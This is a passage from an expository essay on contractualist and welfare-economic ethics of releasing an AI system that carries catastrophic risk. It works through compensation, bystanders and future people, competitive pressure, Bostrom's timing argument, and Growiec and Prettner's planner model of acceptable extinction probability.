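Delay is harder to agree on. Suppose waiting a year halves the 1% risk but reduces everyone's benefit by a tenth. Farah's expected gain falls by about 0.7 units, while Gus's prospects improve by about 0.24. Releasing the system now is better if we compare the two of them, but waiting is better if we add up the whole group's interests. The company could avoid most of the conflict by treating Farah now and delaying everything else.

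### Scattered harms and compensation

Some serious harms from a new technology would affect people independently. Suppose ten million people each face an independent 1% risk of losing 50 units, perhaps because the system sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Farah's and Gus's prospects are the same as before, so an ex ante contractualist still allows the release. But an ex post contractualist can now be certain that some people will suffer the full loss. Even if each person's risk were one in a million, the probability of at least one victim would be above 99.99%. Each person's risk would have to fall below about 2 in 100 million for the worst-off person's discounted complaint to be weaker than Farah's, so it makes no difference to this contractualist whether the company's figure should be 0.1% or 5%.

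Critics think this makes the ex post view absurdly strict. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) replies that a risky activity can be permissible if its victims receive enough compensation. Its main example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury. An airline could pay each victim $500,000, enough to make up for the injury, or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and the victims nothing more.

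The two schemes have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either beforehand. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, they would choose it. Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist therefore can't explain why Jeb should get more than a dollar after losing his arm, which seems callous. Most people are risk averse and would want the insurance, but a large enough advance payment could persuade them to give it up.

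An ex ante contractualist could say that people have a separate duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, the ex ante view is still callous. If the duty is as generous as full compensation, it also makes flying permissible on the ex post view, which then no longer looks too strict. But the second possibility only removes one reason for preferring the ex ante view to the ex post view, and doesn't count against the ex ante view itself.

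Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, argues that everyone who benefits from imposing a risk should share the cost of compensating its victims, and sees this as a case for social insurance. For the invented system, Farah and Gus would contribute, but Ben, who never uses it, would not. With a scattered risk of 1%, compensation would cost about 500 units for every 1,001 people, while the users' benefits total no more than 110, so the users couldn't compensate the victims in full even if they gave up everything they gained.

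They could pay only if p was below about 0.22%, which is also the limit for someone who adds up gains and losses. Requiring full compensation therefore makes total gains and losses matter even if no one adds complaints together, because someone has to pay the compensation. This requirement also makes the estimate of p important again to an ex post contractualist, who needs to know whether the fund will be large enough.

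Compensation can't make a shared catastrophe acceptable, because nobody would be left better off and able to pay it. Endörfer also accepts that no payment can make up for death. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* concludes that society has a collective responsibility to regulate irreversible risks fairly in advance, because compensation fails for them.

If Farah can transfer her benefit, she could compensate the others beforehand. But if p is 1%, her whole expected gain would give each of them less than 0.01 units, against a loss of 0.40. If p is 0.21%, each would lose only about 0.005 units, and she could compensate all of them with roughly half her gain. So transfers could make the release a good bet for everybody, but only if p is between 0.20% and 0.22%.

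### Bystanders and future people

Bystanders such as Ben lower the limit only from 9.2% to 9.1% in the comparison of single complaints, but they could still veto any release under Morgan-Knapp's test.

Future people make an even greater difference to someone who adds up gains and losses. Curran cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that, even on very conservative assumptions, at least 100 trillion people are still to come. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, and each life that never happens counts as a loss of 50 units. If eight billion people gain from the system in the same proportions as Farah's group, the release is worthwhile only if p is below about 1 in 6 million. The bottom of the company's range, 0.1%, is more than 5,000 times higher, so the release isn't worthwhile at any probability in that range. But a system that prevented other causes of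 extinction could benefit future people enormously, which could make the release worthwhile after all.

If contractualists consider people one at a time, future people hardly affect the verdict. A person's complaint doesn't become stronger because trillions of others share it, and people who would never exist because of an extinction may have no complaint at all. If a catastrophe instead left survivors in a ruined world, their descendants would have complaints because they would have to live in it, but each complaint would be discounted in the same way as Ben's.

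### If we don't release it, someone else will

A company might say that if it holds back, a rival will release a similar system and Gus will face the danger anyway. Suppose the rival's system offers the same benefits with a 2% risk. If the company's system would replace the rival's, Gus's expected loss falls from 0.90 to 0.40, and he should welcome the release.

But the rival might not go ahead. If the probability that it does is r, Gus's expected loss when the company holds back is 0.902r, so the company's release is better for him only if r is above about 44%. If both systems were in use and their risks were independent, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 2% to about 3%, which would leave him worse off. To use this defence, the company has to estimate the rival's risk, the probability that the rival will go ahead, and the probability that one system will displace the other.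 It also has to justify these estimates to Gus, and it probably knows less about its rival's system than about its own.

Decision-makers can face real pressure to take the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare the race to build AI to a game whose players can't credibly coordinate and so can't reach the best overall outcome. They expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make the decision for everyone. These people seem unusually willing to accept existential risk, and they may also feel forced to take it.

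This makes the company's prediction about its rival more believable, but Gus can still object, as Ben could, to a principle that lets each company use the others as an excuse. And if the company would go ahead even if its rivals agreed to hold back, competition isn't its real reason for doing so.

### Everyone benefits on balance

This defence is very strong when it is true. If everybody has a positive expected gain, and no available alternative is better for anyone, nobody has an ex ante complaint and the total expected gain is positive too. In the invented case, though, everybody expects to gain from the release only if p is below 0.2%. At 0.21%, the average person still has a slight expected gain, but Gus has an expected loss. A company that says people benefit "on balance" should say whether it means each person or the average.

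In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for a much larger benefit. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. For example, if someone has 40 years left and a successful release would give them 1,000, their life expectancy rises as long as the probability of immediate death is below 96%. The paper's online version says that other important factors must be considered before deciding what is best overall.

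Even if everyone would gain from building the system rather than never building it, they may disagree about when to build it. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. A young woman with a 99% chance of surviving the delay would have a 94% chance of reaching the longer life, up from 90% without the delay. Her grandfather has a 30% chance of surviving the delay, so his chance would fall from 90% to 28.5%.

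His complaint against waiting is much stronger than hers against going ahead. This fits Bostrom's finding that giving extra weight to worse-off people favours earlier development. But if there were more than about 15 people like her for each person like him, adding up their chances would favour delay. The result also depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. If waiting didn't reduce the risk at all, both would want the release now.

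Bostrom argues that under many assumptions, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The company would still need a good estimate of the risk at that point to decide how long to pause.

Surgery also differs in that a patient can refuse an operation without preventing other patients from having theirs, while nobody can opt out of a shared catastrophe. Some of the Australians who refused a 1% risk despite the benefits offered may have been mistaken about their own interests, but a company can't assume that they all were.

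### What would a benevolent planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a planner who cared only about human welfare would accept for faster economic growth. They model a takeover by AI that can do all economically valuable work, not the release of one product. Without the takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. If it happens, either humanity dies out immediately, with probability p, or consumption grows much faster, for example by 30% a year.

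The planner measures welfare with the function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and θ is the degree of risk aversion. When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption. Being dead counts as zero, the same as living at subsistence. The planner also discounts future welfare, here by 3% a year. If W₀ is the total discounted welfare under slow growth and W₁ the total under fast growth, the gamble is worthwhile when

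(1 − p)W₁ > W₀, or in other words when p < 1 − W₀/W₁

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The results vary so much because θ determines whether utility has an upper limit. When θ is 1 or less, utility rises without limit as people get richer, so enough growth can make up for a large risk of extinction. When θ is 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. If they are already close to that limit, growth can add far less utility than extinction would take away. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1.

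If the evidence supported any probability from 0.1% to 5%, a planner with a θ of 1 would accept the gamble across the whole range, and one with a θ of 2 would reject it across the whole range. The choice of p would matter only for a planner with a θ between 1 and 2. But even a planner who accepts a high risk has reason to reduce it. A planner with a θ of 1 would accept a 45% risk for the sake of growth, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk.

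The limit of 0.28% also depends heavily on how good life is now. The published figures fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which puts people within half a percent of the highest possible utility before AI makes them any richer. With a θ of 1.5, the same formula would give a limit of about 8.8% if people started at 50 times subsistence, and about 29% if they started at five times.

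A single planner's limit can therefore hide a conflict between people with the same attitude to risk. Someone living close to subsistence could reasonably want a gamble that a rich person would refuse, provided the poor person would share in the growth. The model sets inequality aside by assuming one level of consumption for humanity. If the owners of the AI systems kept most of the gains, the poor person, much like Ben, would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else and have little to gain from taking it.
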